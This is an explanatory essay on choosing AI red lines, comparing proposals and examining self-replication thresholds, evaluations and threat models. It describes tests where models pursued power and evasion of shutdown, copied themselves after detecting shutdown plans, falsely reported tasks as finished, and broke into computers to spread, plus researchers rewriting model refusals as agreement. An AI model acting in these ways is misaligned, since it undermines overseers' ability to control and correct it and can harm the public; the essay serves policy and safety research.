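# Choosing red lines for AI: thresholds that are easy to grasp and thresholds that track catastrophic risk

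## What a red line is and what makes one good

A red line for artificial intelligence (AI) is a limit on what an AI system can do, or on how it behaves, that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments once a system crosses it. The response might be a pause in development, a block on release or much tighter security. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces AI red lines to the arms control treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines, which treat certain risks as intolerable and prohibit them outright. Proposals for AI differ over which dangers deserve a red line. Some candidates are easy to picture, such as a program copying itself onto other computers. Others, such as AI speeding up the research that produces better AI, are harder to picture and measure, though many researchers think they matter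 more.

The term "red line" has two slightly different senses. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a civil-society campaign aimed at governments, defines red lines as prohibitions on uses or behaviours too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, treats them as particular thresholds that trigger large responses. Under the first definition, someone has to show in advance that a system will not cross the line, rather than notice once it has. The two senses overlap in practice because a prohibition has little force unless a breach brings a response.

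### Thresholds, commitments and frameworks

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability, set in a company policy or a law, at which specified safeguards are required. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses the term in much the same way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the company as saying that reaching a threshold signals that risk would rise meaningfully under the existing safeguards, so the company must upgrade them. Some thresholds require only modest safeguards, while those that can stop a release or a training run are red lines.

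An if-then commitment specifies what a developer will do if a model crosses a threshold. In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Holden Karnofsky described the general form as follows: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if they are not ready. His detailed example is a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The developer would have to offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and store its weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that could not do both should not deploy the model or even keep it.

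Part of the appeal is political. Someone who expects the dangerous capability next year can sign the same commitment as someone who thinks it will never arrive, because the second person thinks the commitment will require little beyond some testing. Karnofsky also recommended a buffer, with safeguards required once tests suggest that the capability is near, because a test that detects it only once it has arrived leaves no time to prepare.

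A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy linking capability thresholds to safeguards. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published such policies by 2024, and 16 developers signed similar commitments at that year's AI summit in Seoul. The early frameworks differed in how strictly they bound the developer. OpenAI graded each risk as low, medium, high or critical. After accounting for safeguards, it allowed deployment only at medium or below and further development only at high or below. Google DeepMind named its critical levels but planned to choose safeguards case by case.

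All of these instruments measure what a model can do, not how much harm it will cause. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) contrasts them with older safety rules. US aviation guidance limits the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK nuclear industry treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. AI frameworks have no such numbers and instead use capability as a measurable proxy for danger. Jackson and colleagues add that the harm also depends on who uses the model and how well defended the targets are, and that a phrase such as "meaningful uplift" (how much better people perform with AI help than without it) is too vague to enforce consistently. A capability line can therefore be in the wrong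 place even if the test for it works perfectly.

### What people have proposed

The best-known early list came out of a meeting in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), an account from one of the hosts, the participants included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. They presented the result to senior Chinese officials on the second day. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five lines:

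- **Autonomous replication or improvement:** no system should have the ability to copy itself, or to make itself better, unless people expressly approve and help.
- **Power seeking:** no system should act to increase its power and influence unduly.
- **Weapons:** no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction.
- **Cyberattacks:** no system should be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
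- **Deception:** no system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it could or would cross the other four lines.

The scientists put the burden of proof on developers and asked governments to register models and training runs above certain levels of computing power or capability. A later IDAIS statement, on AI safety as a global public good, again called for developers to show their domestic authorities that their systems will not cross such red lines.

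The replication-or-improvement line covers two different things. Almost anyone can imagine copying, and a working copy either exists on another machine or it does not. Improvement comes in degrees and has no obvious starting point. One researcher in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* pointed out that a compiler optimisation, a routine technique for making software run faster, could count as a kind of self-improvement. The approval clause also affects the two differently. A copy that escapes its developer is by definition unapproved, but a company that sets its models to work on their successors has approved that work. Read literally, the line would not be crossed even if AI research accelerated enormously under human direction.

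Later texts kept replication and self-improvement in a single red line and named it after replication, which is easier to picture. The Global Call lists "autonomous self-replication" and explains it as systems replicating or significantly improving themselves without human authorisation. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, does the same, then praises the red line for involving identifiable actions and outcomes. That description fits replication fairly well, but improvement much less so.

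The Global Call opened on 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, with more than 200 prominent signatories, and has since passed 300. It urges governments to reach an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines", with enforcement, by the end of 2026. The organisers endorse no particular line, but they give examples, revised since the launch, in two categories. The first covers uses of AI and lists control of nuclear weapons, lethal autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, impersonation of humans, harm to children and superhuman persuasion on a large scale. The second covers behaviours of AI systems and lists offensive hacking, help with weapons of mass destruction and self-replication. It also includes a "termination principle", which would prohibit any system that people could not shut down immediately after losing control of it.

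The organisers report that six domains came up independently at every workshop they held: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear uplift; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; autonomous weapons; mass manipulation; and children's safety. AI research was not a separate domain. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that existing national rules mostly target uses, while the international debate is largely about capabilities. Negotiators would therefore have little national practice to draw on for the most severe harms.

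### Two lists of criteria

Few proposals explain why they include one line and leave out another. Two do, and they start from different places.

In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (March 2025), a group that included the computer scientist Stuart Russell named three desirable properties of a red line. Clarity means that the prohibited behaviour is well defined and measurable. Obvious unacceptability means that a violation is a severe harm and plainly offends social norms. Universality means that the line holds across contexts, places and times. The group offered nine examples, including self-replication, breaking into computers, defamation and discrimination, but conceded that several do not fully meet these criteria. Advice on weapons of mass destruction is hard to define because what counts as effective advice depends on what the user already knows and intends. Defamation and discrimination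 do not meet the universality criterion because the law differs from country to country.

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, began from the damage. A "tripwire" is his word for the capability in the "if" half of an if-then commitment, and he asked five things of it:

1. It connects to a plausible account of how the capability would put society at risk.
2. Cutting that risk to a low level could take difficult safeguards. (If the fix is cheap and quick, developers can simply apply it early.)
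3. Without those safeguards the potential damage is very high. He looked for a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion.
4. Its description can guide the design of "limit evals".
5. The capability might emerge relatively soon.

Karnofsky's damage figures are high. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and that dollar amount is a tenth of Karnofsky's lower figure.

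A limit eval is the hardest test of a capability that anyone could, in principle, run and use for decisions within a year or so. For biological weapons, the model might have to guide an amateur all the way through a harmless laboratory task as difficult as making the weapon. Such tests are slow and expensive, and Karnofsky did not expect developers to run them routinely. Their main use is as a basis for designing cheaper tests. Any skill that a model needs to pass the limit eval can serve as a quick test, and a model that fails it very probably lacks the dangerous capability too, though passing it proves little. If a model passes the limit eval itself, there is no practical way left to show that it is safe, and Karnofsky argued that the developer should then assume a strong possibility of danger and act accordingly.

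He arrived at six candidates: helping a non-expert make a chemical or biological weapon, raising a middling state weapons programme to the level of top experts, doing the same for a state's cyber operations, greatly speeding up the discovery or exploitation of software flaws, making professional persuasion far more cost-effective, and automating or dramatically accelerating AI research. Self-replication is absent. He did not explain that omission, although he wrote that he had dropped some candidates where another tripwire gave a good early warning of the same risk. He kept AI research partly for that reason, since he expected AI to become good at AI research before it became good at research in general. (Karnofsky discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse. He also calls the list a sketch, and offers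 no in-depth analysis of any single risk.)

| Candidate line | IDAIS, Beijing | Global Call for AI Red Lines | World Economic Forum | Karnofsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying itself | Yes, joined to improvement | Yes, joined to improvement | Yes | No |
| Improving itself or automating AI research | Yes, joined to copying | Yes, joined to copying | No | Yes |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, two tripwires |
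| Cyberattack | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, two tripwires |
| Large-scale persuasion | No | Yes | No | Yes |

All four lists include weapons and hacking. The two with explicit criteria differ on the other technical red lines. The World Economic Forum group includes self-replication but not AI research, and Karnofsky does the reverse. This roughly fits their criteria. The group wants red lines to be clear and obvious, which favours events that people can recognise. Karnofsky uses a damage threshold, which favours whatever leads to the largest losses, even if it is hard to define.

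### Legibility and importance

A red line's legibility is how easily people can understand and check it. Its importance is how closely crossing it is tied to a rise in the risk of catastrophe. Legibility is worth breaking down further because a line can do well on one part and badly on another.

One quality of a good red line is that a non-expert can picture it being crossed. A minister who can imagine the event can explain to voters why it calls for a response.

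Another criterion is whether a tester with access to the system can tell which side of the line it falls on. The OECD.AI article suggests describing one case that is definitely acceptable and one that is definitely not, then working through examples to narrow the grey area between them. It gives power seeking as a hard case. A model that acquires more computing power to finish a task its user set has gained resources, and it is hard to say when that becomes "undue".

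Outsiders should also be able to verify whether a red line has been crossed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes verification as whatever gives one party greater confidence that another is keeping to the rules, and treats a well-resourced state that cheats in secret as the main threat. Even if a company runs an excellent test in its own laboratory, a rival government may have only the company's word for the result.

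Self-replication is easy to picture and fairly easy to test for, although researchers dispute what the tests show. AI research is hard to picture and hard to test for, and the test results are hard to interpret. Some of the researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* thought this difference was not a coincidence. One said that the more concrete a red line is, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the abstract danger behind it.

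### Training compute, a line that is easy to check

Limits on training compute are the clearest example of that trade-off, and one is already law. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps, or floating-point operations, used to train a model. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A US executive order required developers to report models above 10^26, until the government revoked it.

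The EU's training-compute threshold of 10^25 operations is hard to picture, but *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists three advantages that make compute easier to check: fairly authoritative methods exist for measuring it, developers can estimate it before they build the model, and the operators of computing facilities may be able to verify it from outside. Estimates made without access to the facilities are less certain. By mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimated to be above the EU threshold, and 22 more that it believed to be below but could not rule out. Where developers had published too little, it often inferred the compute from test scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

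The larger problem is that training compute is an unreliable measure of what a model can do. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slow end, a capability that takes 10^25 operations today would need only 10^24 after about two years, and at the fast end after about seven months. Developers can also move computation from training to use by letting a model reason for longer or make many attempts. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of a capability that would need 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 in one that uses more computation when answering. Neither the EU threshold nor the American one counted computation during use.

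A fixed line also catches more models as ordinary training runs grow. The first model above 10^26 in Epoch AI's data was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, and Epoch projected about 30 by the start of 2027. The EU law requires the European Commission to amend the law's threshold when technology makes that necessary. Experts and member states had urged an update, but as of April 2026 the Commission had not committed to one (Bertuzzi 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

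Ansari seems right that training compute is useful as a first filter for deciding which models to examine more closely, but not enough on its own. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) allows for cautious thresholds of this kind where regulators cannot target the danger precisely, provided they reassess the thresholds periodically.

### A rough way to weigh one line against another

A simple formula shows how importance and legibility combine. It is only an illustration:

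chance of a timely response = chance that a crossing precedes the danger × chance that someone recognises the crossing × chance that someone then acts

A red line's importance depends on how likely it is to be crossed before a catastrophe. Whether people recognize the crossing depends mostly on testing and outside verification, and they should be more likely to act on it if the line is easy to picture. Each probability assumes that the step before it has happened. The numbers below are invented.

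| Line | Crossing precedes danger | Recognised | Acted on | Timely response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vivid | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.30 |
| Diffuse | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.23 |
| Diffuse, with better tests | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.36 |

With these figures, the vivid line initially does better, even though most routes to catastrophe don't cross it, because people nearly always notice a crossing and usually respond. The diffuse line does better once improved tests raise the chance of recognizing a crossing above about 0.68. Raising the chance of action from 0.5 to 0.8 without changing the tests would help exactly as much as the better tests, so a good explanation of a diffuse danger can be as valuable as a good way to measure it.

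The lines also differ in how much they could improve. With perfect tests and perfect resolve, the vivid line could reach only 0.4, because 60% of the danger in this example never crosses it, while the diffuse line could reach 0.9. Whether any real pair of lines looks like this is an empirical question, and someone who believes that most AI catastrophes would begin with an escaped copy should put a much higher number in the first column for self-replication.

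The formula leaves out false alarms, which is a serious omission because a regulator could push the first number close to 1 by drawing the line so low that every new model crosses it. One interviewee in the study of AI researchers warned that lines set too early could handicap beneficial development. Another called a red line "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", because it responds only to the crossing. How many false alarms are tolerable depends on the stakes. If a pause costs $1 billion and would reliably prevent a $100 billion catastrophe, pausing breaks even when one alarm in a hundred is real. But a government that has been through several pointless pauses may well ignore the next alarm, which would also lower the chance of action.

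## Self-replication: how a convenient test became a red line

Self-replication entered AI policy through a test. In early 2023 ARC Evals, a small project inside the Alignment Research Center, tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude could survive and spread without human help. Beth Barnes ran the project, which later became the independent organization METR. According to METR, the project's early advisers included Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky's own list of tripwires, written nearly two years after the test, did not include replication.

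The researchers told the model that it was running on a cloud server, gave it ways to run code and browse the web, and set it the goal of gaining power and becoming hard to shut down. It wrote plans, and the researchers worked through them with it one step at a time, giving it the real output of each command and sometimes playing the people it tried to deceive. GPT-4 was ineffective at the task. METR published an account of the test on 17 March 2023.

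Exam-style benchmarks could show that a model knew a lot, but not what it could do unsupervised. Researchers chose to test self-replication because it figured in some of the simplest stories of AI takeover, and because they could break it into steps and try them. Defenders of the project said at the time that replication was neither necessary nor sufficient for a takeover.

The fuller version came at the end of that year, when Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, defined "autonomous replication and adaptation", or ARA. A system has this ability to the extent that it can do all of the following on its own:

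- make money, honestly or otherwise;
- turn money or other resources into more computing power;
- install its weights and supporting software on new machines, and improve itself;
- notice when a strategy is failing and try something else.

They wrote 12 tasks, ranging from finding a password in a file system to stealing a consenting student's university login with a fake email. All 12 were meant to be easier than replicating in the real world, so a model that failed most of them very probably could not replicate. Four agents, three built on GPT-4 and one on Claude, completed only the easiest. The agent trying to steal the student's login took more than a hundred actions but researched a different person with the same name.

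The tests measured ability and deliberately ignored willingness. When a model refused a step, a researcher rewrote the refusal as agreement and let the model continue. This happened ten times in the login task. A pass would therefore have shown only that a model could replicate if something pushed it to. Although the models failed, Kinniment and colleagues did not think their results could rule out the ability in the next generation of models, or even in better-tuned versions of the same ones.

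Barnes gave a further reason for the choice in *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, a July 2024 podcast interview with Filan. Any safety test depends on the testers having tried at least as hard to draw out a dangerous ability as anyone will later. Suppose a team spends three months trying to get useful weapons advice from a model and fails. Their failure is decent evidence as long as the model stays under human control with limited resources. If the model could earn money, run thousands of copies of itself and spend years on the same problem, it could put in far more effort than the team did, and their failure would be weak evidence. On this view, other safety tests stop being reliable once a model can replicate, whatever harm the copies themselves might do.

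### Getting out and multiplying

People often confuse self-exfiltration with self-replication, but either can happen without the other. A system self-exfiltrates when it copies its own weights out of its developer's control, and self-replicates when it sets up working copies of itself on other computers without human help.

| Event | Self-exfiltration | Self-replication |
|---|---|---|
| A model copies its weights to an outside server, where nothing runs them | Yes | No |
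| Thieves take the weights and start an agent, which then sets up more copies by itself | No | Yes |
| An agent starts unapproved copies on other machines inside its developer's data centre | No | Yes |
| A model copies itself out, rents machines and keeps spreading | Yes | Yes |

Kinniment and colleagues deliberately left escape out of their definition. They wanted a threshold that would still be useful after a model's weights had been leaked or stolen, when whoever holds them can retrain the model to be more dangerous. The same reasoning covers models whose developers publish the weights, since those models are not confined in the first place.

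The distinction affects what a government would have to do. Better security at the developer, such as limits on how much data can leave its network, makes exfiltration harder but has no effect on a model that anyone can download. A red line that mentions only escape would omit the case in the table's second row, the case that worried the most committed advocates of a replication line.

### An agent that pays its own way

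Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, of the French AI safety organisation Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), argued in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (2024) that policymakers were neglecting the danger and that the world needed a non-proliferation treaty. He had also published an op-ed with Yoshua Bengio calling for red lines on systems that could replicate with complete autonomy.

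His argument starts from rent. Suppose a suitable chip costs $1 an hour. If an agent can reliably earn $1 an hour, Segerie wrote, "you have something like an exponential process." Strictly, an agent that earns exactly its rent can only stay alive. Growth needs a surplus, and the speed of growth depends on how large the surplus is compared with the cost of starting another copy:

time to fund one new copy = start-up cost ÷ (hourly earnings − hourly rent)

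This example uses Segerie's rent of $1 an hour and assumes that a new copy needs one day's rent, $24, in advance. The start-up cost and the earnings below are invented.

| Earnings per hour | Time to fund a copy | Copies after 30 days, starting from one |
|---|---|---|
| $0.90 | Never | None, once savings run out |
| $1.00 | Never | 1 |
| $1.10 | 10 days | 8 |
| $2.00 | 1 day | About 1 billion |

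The agents would run out of chips and customers long before reaching the last figure, and Segerie himself expected the population to level off. But the table shows why the idea alarmed him. A small improvement in earning power, from 90 cents to $1.10, is enough to make agents multiply instead of dying out, and it could happen without any dramatic event in the laboratory.

The example is generous to the agent in a couple of ways. Large models do not fit on one chip. A model with five terabytes of weights would need roughly eight to twelve servers with eight high-end chips each, so at Segerie's price the first installation would have to bring in $64 to $96 an hour. (It could also do many jobs at once, which makes this less of an obstacle than it sounds.)

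Competition is a bigger problem for the arithmetic. If an agent can profit by selling its work, so can a company that runs the same kind of agent legally, and companies will keep adding agents until the price of the work falls close to the cost of the computing. That leaves no surplus for a rogue agent, which would have to find income that legitimate firms turn down or run on stolen machines. The $1 threshold doesn't apply to an agent that steals its computing power, which is limited instead by how many machines it can break into and keep.

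Segerie also argued that nobody could undo the spread. Once a sufficiently capable model is public, thousands of people have the file. Shutting down the internet would cut off the logistics that feed cities, and it might still fail because a copy could lie dormant on a private computer and start again later. The copies that avoid detection would persist, so selection would favour self-preservation whatever goals the original had. Segerie put a 60% probability on a gradual, irreversible loss of control if AI reaches replication with full adaptation, meaning agents that can hide and resist shutdown. But he thought the first replicating agents would probably be "very dumb" and that people might well stop them.

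Others objected that replication was too early for a red line. Segerie partly agreed, but he wanted some line before AI reached human level, and replication was one of the last available. I think that argument is more defensible than saying that replication is where the danger lies.

### The compute gap

The critics who replied to Segerie's post on the forum LessWrong thought he was worried about the wrong agents. They argued that a rogue agent would operate at the fringes of society and constantly have to avoid being found. To remain a serious threat, it would also have to improve as fast as the leading laboratories' models, with far less computing power. Even if rogue agents somehow held 1% of the world's AI chips, a company with 20% could run 20 times as many experiments. They also argued that an agent spending millions of dollars would look to the police much like any other large criminal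 organisation.

The critics accepted that a superintelligent system might manage all this. For systems around human level, they worried more about the millions of models that people deploy on purpose, some of them in sensitive work such as AI research. A misaligned model in that position does not need to earn money to rent chips or hide from anyone, because the organization deploying it supplies the chips and the access.

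They also claimed that evaluators had introduced replication mainly as a benchmark, something concrete that roughly correlated with other dangers and was easier to measure. People had then mistaken it, they said, for a threat model, an account of how a catastrophe would come about.

The record supports much of this, but Kinniment and colleagues also described harms that large populations of copies might cause, including ransomware and blackmail on a huge scale, so replication was never purely a measurement tool. Barnes's explanation to Filan lies somewhere in between. METR was looking for the earliest way in which models could do very destructive things, and she expected a model that could gather resources and coordinate its copies to become dangerous sooner than one confined to a narrow job. She said plainly that this was not a claim about where most of the risk comes from, and a red line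 based on the earliest danger can easily be far from where the risk is greatest.

The compute gap is a strong objection as long as the laboratories keep racing. It weakens if governments persuade them to slow down, because rogue agents would not pause. One participant in the exchange guessed that capable rogue AIs might make a serious slowdown 20% less likely to work. Another replied that a world organised enough to pause the laboratories could also keep chips from rogue agents. That may be true, but inspecting a few known companies seems much easier than finding every hidden server.

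A more modest position between the two camps held that a developer that can rule out replication has also ruled out most of the direct danger. Earning some money and setting up a server takes only the skill of a decent software engineer, so a model that cannot do it is unlikely to be capable of expert hacking or of outwitting a government. This makes replication a cautious threshold, and it reduces the testing needed because one set of tests can replace many.

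It is reassuring when a model fails an easy self-replication test, but passing is little evidence of whether it can do the harder things that would make it catastrophic. The threshold is therefore most useful while models are well below it, and becomes steadily less informative as they approach and pass it. It also doesn't cover a model that has been given wide permissions inside a laboratory, which could sabotage research or security even if it couldn't keep itself running outside for a day.

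### Could anyone shut them down?

Segerie's claim that the spread would be irreversible depends on whether the agents could obtain chips, keep them running and avoid the authorities, not on whether they could catch up with AI labs. METR examined whether agents could do those three things in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024) and found no decisive barrier to large-scale replication.

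Chips that can run AI models are scattered around the world. Many are untracked, and sellers and landlords often ask few questions. Strict rules in one country would still leave other countries with laxer ones. A population of AI copies split into many small, separate groups would also be hard to eliminate, as governments have found with insurgents and criminal hackers. None of this requires superhuman ability, although much of it is difficult.

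However, rogue agents could be hard to eradicate without being powerful. People who made this case in 2024 expected governments to be able to keep the agents away from most of the chip supply and the agents' position to worsen as controls on new chips tightened, and they did not predict a takeover. METR found no decisive barrier but still chose not to prioritise a dedicated threshold for replication.

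By 2026 the argument had shifted to smaller models. The largest models need expensive machines whose owners have a strong incentive to watch for intruders, but a small model runs on an ordinary computer with a good graphics card. Researchers had shown that agents built on small, freely available models could spread through a test network like a computer worm, running new copies on the machines they captured. Optimists answered that defenders have much better models and can use them to find and fix vulnerabilities first. Security practitioners were less sure, since many organisations leave well-known vulnerabilities unpatched for years.

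Both sides of that later debate were mostly talking about a lasting criminal nuisance, possibly a very damaging one, that could disable hospitals and public services. That may well justify a strong response, but it is a different danger from loss of control, which was the reason replication appeared on lists of red lines. A government would want to know which of the two dangers its red line was meant to prevent.

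### Out of the main thresholds

Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, made replication a formal threshold. A model that showed certain precursors of the ability would count as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) and need stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), effective 15 October 2024, replaced this threshold with a "checkpoint". When a model reaches the checkpoint, the company must examine it more closely, but ASL-3 does not automatically apply. According to AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, an entry in a database of AI governance documents, the capabilities that call for ASL-3 under the new version are help with weapons of mass destruction and autonomous research and development.

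Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described the overall revision as "more flexible and nuanced". Critics objected that a firm commitment had become a promise to reconsider, and that the company had not explained why. They also noticed that the 2023 policy used the term "containment", which covers a model trying to take its own weights as well as theft by people, while the new policy referred only to security.

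OpenAI followed in April 2025. Its revised Preparedness Framework set thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, but moved autonomous replication to a list of "research categories", which the company would keep studying without making the same commitments.

By mid-2024, METR had already shifted its attention. Barnes told Filan that it was concentrating on AI research because a model that substantially sped up this research could make every other danger arrive sooner. She hesitated to call even that a threat model, and thought of it more as a way of judging how early to stop. By late 2025, METR's *Progress Report* (2025) placed autonomous capabilities and the automation of AI research in a single workstream, aimed at predicting which abilities could lead to loss of control.

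Anthropic has since restructured its policy again. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Its main sections cover a safety roadmap, risk reports and governance, and an appendix has notes on the old safety levels.

These demotions can be defended on the grounds that if replication was a stand-in for other dangers, a company that can test for those dangers more directly has less need of it. But the timing suggests that the companies may also have wanted to avoid a threshold that would begin to constrain them as their models approached it. Outsiders can't easily tell these explanations apart, and both may be true. Either way, the companies gave up a fairly concrete test and put more weight on AI research, where it is much harder to say what counts as crossing the line.

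Replication may also be less persuasive to politicians than its supporters assume. People involved in AI policy said in the 2024 discussion that colleagues avoided the subject because it sounded weird, and preferred to talk about biological weapons. One imagined an official shrugging at the news that an AI could copy itself, since people copy files all the time. Self-copying is easy to picture, but it is alarming only because of the further steps about money, chips and recall. Campaigners still kept it as a red line. The Global Call included self-replication among its examples when it opened in September 2025, although Anthropic and OpenAI had already removed it from their main thresholds.

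## Self-replication: what the tests show and why crossing is disputed

Researchers disagree about whether AI has crossed the red line for self-replication, mainly because they have set models different tasks. A simple test is to put a model on a computer, ask it to copy itself and check whether a second copy is running. Several groups have done roughly this since late 2024, and one announced straight away that AI had crossed the line. Others used the term "self-replication" for a different task and concluded that it had not.

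### The Fudan experiments

In December 2024, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai released *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, in versions with about 70 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). Both are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The researchers avoided closed models such as OpenAI's o1 because a copied agent would still send its queries to OpenAI's servers, and the company could stop the original and the copy by turning those servers off.

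The researchers counted a trial as successful if a running AI system, without human intervention, created another with the same functions that kept running separately from the first. They connected each model to software that let it type commands, prompted it to plan three steps ahead, and told it to "replicate yourself as a running instance on the local device". Qwen succeeded in nine trials out of ten and Llama in five. Neither model refused. In three trials, Llama did not work out how to do the task, and sometimes started a dummy program in place of the model. In another failed trial, a system ended the run by shutting down its own model while trying to clear a software conflict.

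Ten trials give only a rough estimate of a success rate. The 95% interval runs from about 19% to 81% for Llama and from about 55% to nearly 100% for Qwen. This uncertainty hardly affects the main claim, since one genuine success is enough to show that a system can do the task.

Critics objected to the task itself. The server had eight high-end chips, enough to run two copies at once, and the model started in a folder that held its own weights and the scripts for launching them. It still had to copy files, check connections, fix errors and start programs. Pan and colleagues left the harder parts of METR's 2023 definition, such as earning money to pay for chips, to future work. In an earlier run on two networked computers, a system copied itself from one to the other, but the published success rates come from the single prepared server.

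The Beijing scientists' red line exempts copying that people approve and help with, but this doesn't settle whether the Fudan tests crossed it. The Fudan researchers asked for the copy, which looks like approval, and set out everything the model needed, which looks like help. However, the line concerns ability, and a system that can copy itself on request could presumably do so without being asked.

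Three months later, the group answered some of the criticism in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), which tested 32 systems and reported that 11 could replicate. The smallest of these had 14 billion parameters and could run on a personal computer. As model size rose from 14 billion to 123 billion parameters, the success rate rose from 10% to 70%. This time the system had to log in to a separate target device and install missing software. However, the device was a walled-off environment on a physical server in the laboratory, and the definition of replication still assumed that the system had access to it.

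The 2025 study also touched on whether a system would replicate without being told to, which METR had deliberately left out of its tests. In one scenario, the system was working on an unrelated task when it came across signs that people intended to shut it down. Pan and colleagues reported that it sometimes then copied itself elsewhere. The shutdown scenario in their 2024 paper was much weaker evidence, because the researchers had added code that detected the shutdown signal and ordered the system to replicate.

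### RepliBench: replication in parts

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, instead worked out which abilities an agent would need to replicate outside a laboratory and tested them separately. Its test suite, *RepliBench*, has 20 families of tasks in four areas.

| Ability | Example task | How the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Copy a model's weights to another server despite security measures | Struggled against the more realistic defences |
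| Obtaining resources | Open a cloud computing account, or pass an identity check | Good at renting computers and moving cryptocurrency, but failed the identity check completely |
| Getting onto computers | Set up copies across a network that can repeat the task themselves | Struggled to build a reliable installation from scratch |
| Persisting | Build a system for controlling many machines | Struggled to keep lasting access |

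The best model had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of the 20 in their hardest versions. That is a generous way to score. If every attempt has the same independent chance of success, a rate of only 6.7% is enough to reach the halfway mark:

1 − (1 − 0.067)^10 ≈ 0.5

Suppose an agent needs to complete four steps and is this good at each. It will complete all four in about one in 50,000 runs if it gets one try per step, and in about one in 16 if it gets ten. How worrying the scores are therefore depends on how often a real agent could fail without anyone noticing.

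Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, who built the benchmark, concluded that the models did not yet pose a "credible threat of self-replication" but were improving rapidly. Some failures may have understated what the models could do, because in some runs a model reported a task as finished without having done anything, or recognized that it was in a simulation and refused to continue.

In the same year, a university group found that 11 systems could replicate and a government laboratory found that stronger ones could not. Both findings can be correct. The Fudan systems had to start one working copy on a machine they could already use, while RepliBench also tested whether an agent could get its weights past security, cover its own costs and keep control of its machines.

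AISI cautioned that a model that fails some of the benchmark's necessary tasks probably cannot replicate, but that passing them all separately would not guarantee that it could combine them. Even the conclusion that a failing model cannot replicate assumes that the designers chose the right route to replication. The identity check stops an agent that needs a bank account, but an agent that takes over other people's computers doesn't need an account.

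### Copies that spread by breaking in

Several tests in 2026 followed that other route. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, described a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) that adapts its attack to each target. It runs open-weight models using the computing power of the machines it has captured. The researchers called this a fundamentally new threat because patching a fixed list of flaws can stop an ordinary worm but not one that looks for new ways in.

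In May, Palisade Research reported tests in which agents had to break into another computer and leave a working copy of themselves there. According to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, the success rate rose within 12 months from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's best models and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI's. An agent running on Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, moved between test computers in the United States, Canada, Finland and India. Each move took about 50 minutes, and nobody told the agent which weaknesses to look for.

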